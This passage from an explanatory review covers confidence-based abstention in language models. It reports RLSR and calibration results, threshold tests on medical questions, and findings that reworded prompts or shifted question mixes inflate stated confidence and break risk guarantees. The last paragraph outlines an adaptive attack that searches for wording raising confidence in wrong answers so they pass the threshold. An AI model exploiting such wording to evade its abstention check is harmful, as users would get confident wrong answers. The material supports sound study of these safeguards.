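Training that rewarded only correctness gave a worse AURC on new datasets than no extra training. RLSR's lead comes mostly from better ranking of answers by confidence, since the trained models had similar accuracy at full coverage. On familiar questions, RLSR's calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the model trained for calibration. Its stated confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy, so a user needs labelled answers to set the confidence threshold for abstaining.

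The researchers also set thresholds for 75% accuracy on medical examination questions and tested them on 1,273 others. RLSR answered 3.0% of these (38 questions) with 78.9% accuracy, and the model trained for calibration answered 1.4% (18 questions) with 72.2% accuracy. With so few answers, RLSR's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, so the test doesn't establish that RLSR meets the target or that the other model misses it. RLSR's threshold could not be made stricter because it was already a stated confidence of 1.0, the highest possible.

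### Altered prompts

A model's stated confidence can change with the prompt even when the question stays the same. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that criticism, approval and irrelevant cues in the prompt raised stated confidence but weakened its link with confidence from token probabilities. When stated confidence rises, more answers pass a fixed threshold, with no sign that they are better. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was less stable when researchers reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the prompt for the answer.

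*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes et al., 2026) sets thresholds for multiple-choice questions to keep selective risk below a limit. It reports that recalibrating the thresholds restores this guarantee after the prompts change, which implies that thresholds set for the old prompts can't be relied on for the new ones. Recalibrating requires labelled answers to the new prompts.

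A change in the mix of questions can have a similar effect. In the same study, with a single threshold for all questions, risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after the proportions of question groups shifted. Separate thresholds by topic and difficulty prevented this on ARC-Challenge for two of the three models, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 points.

Nobody chose these prompts to defeat an abstention threshold, so they are not adaptive attacks. An attacker who searched for the wording that most raises the model's confidence in wrong answers could get more of those answers past the threshold.
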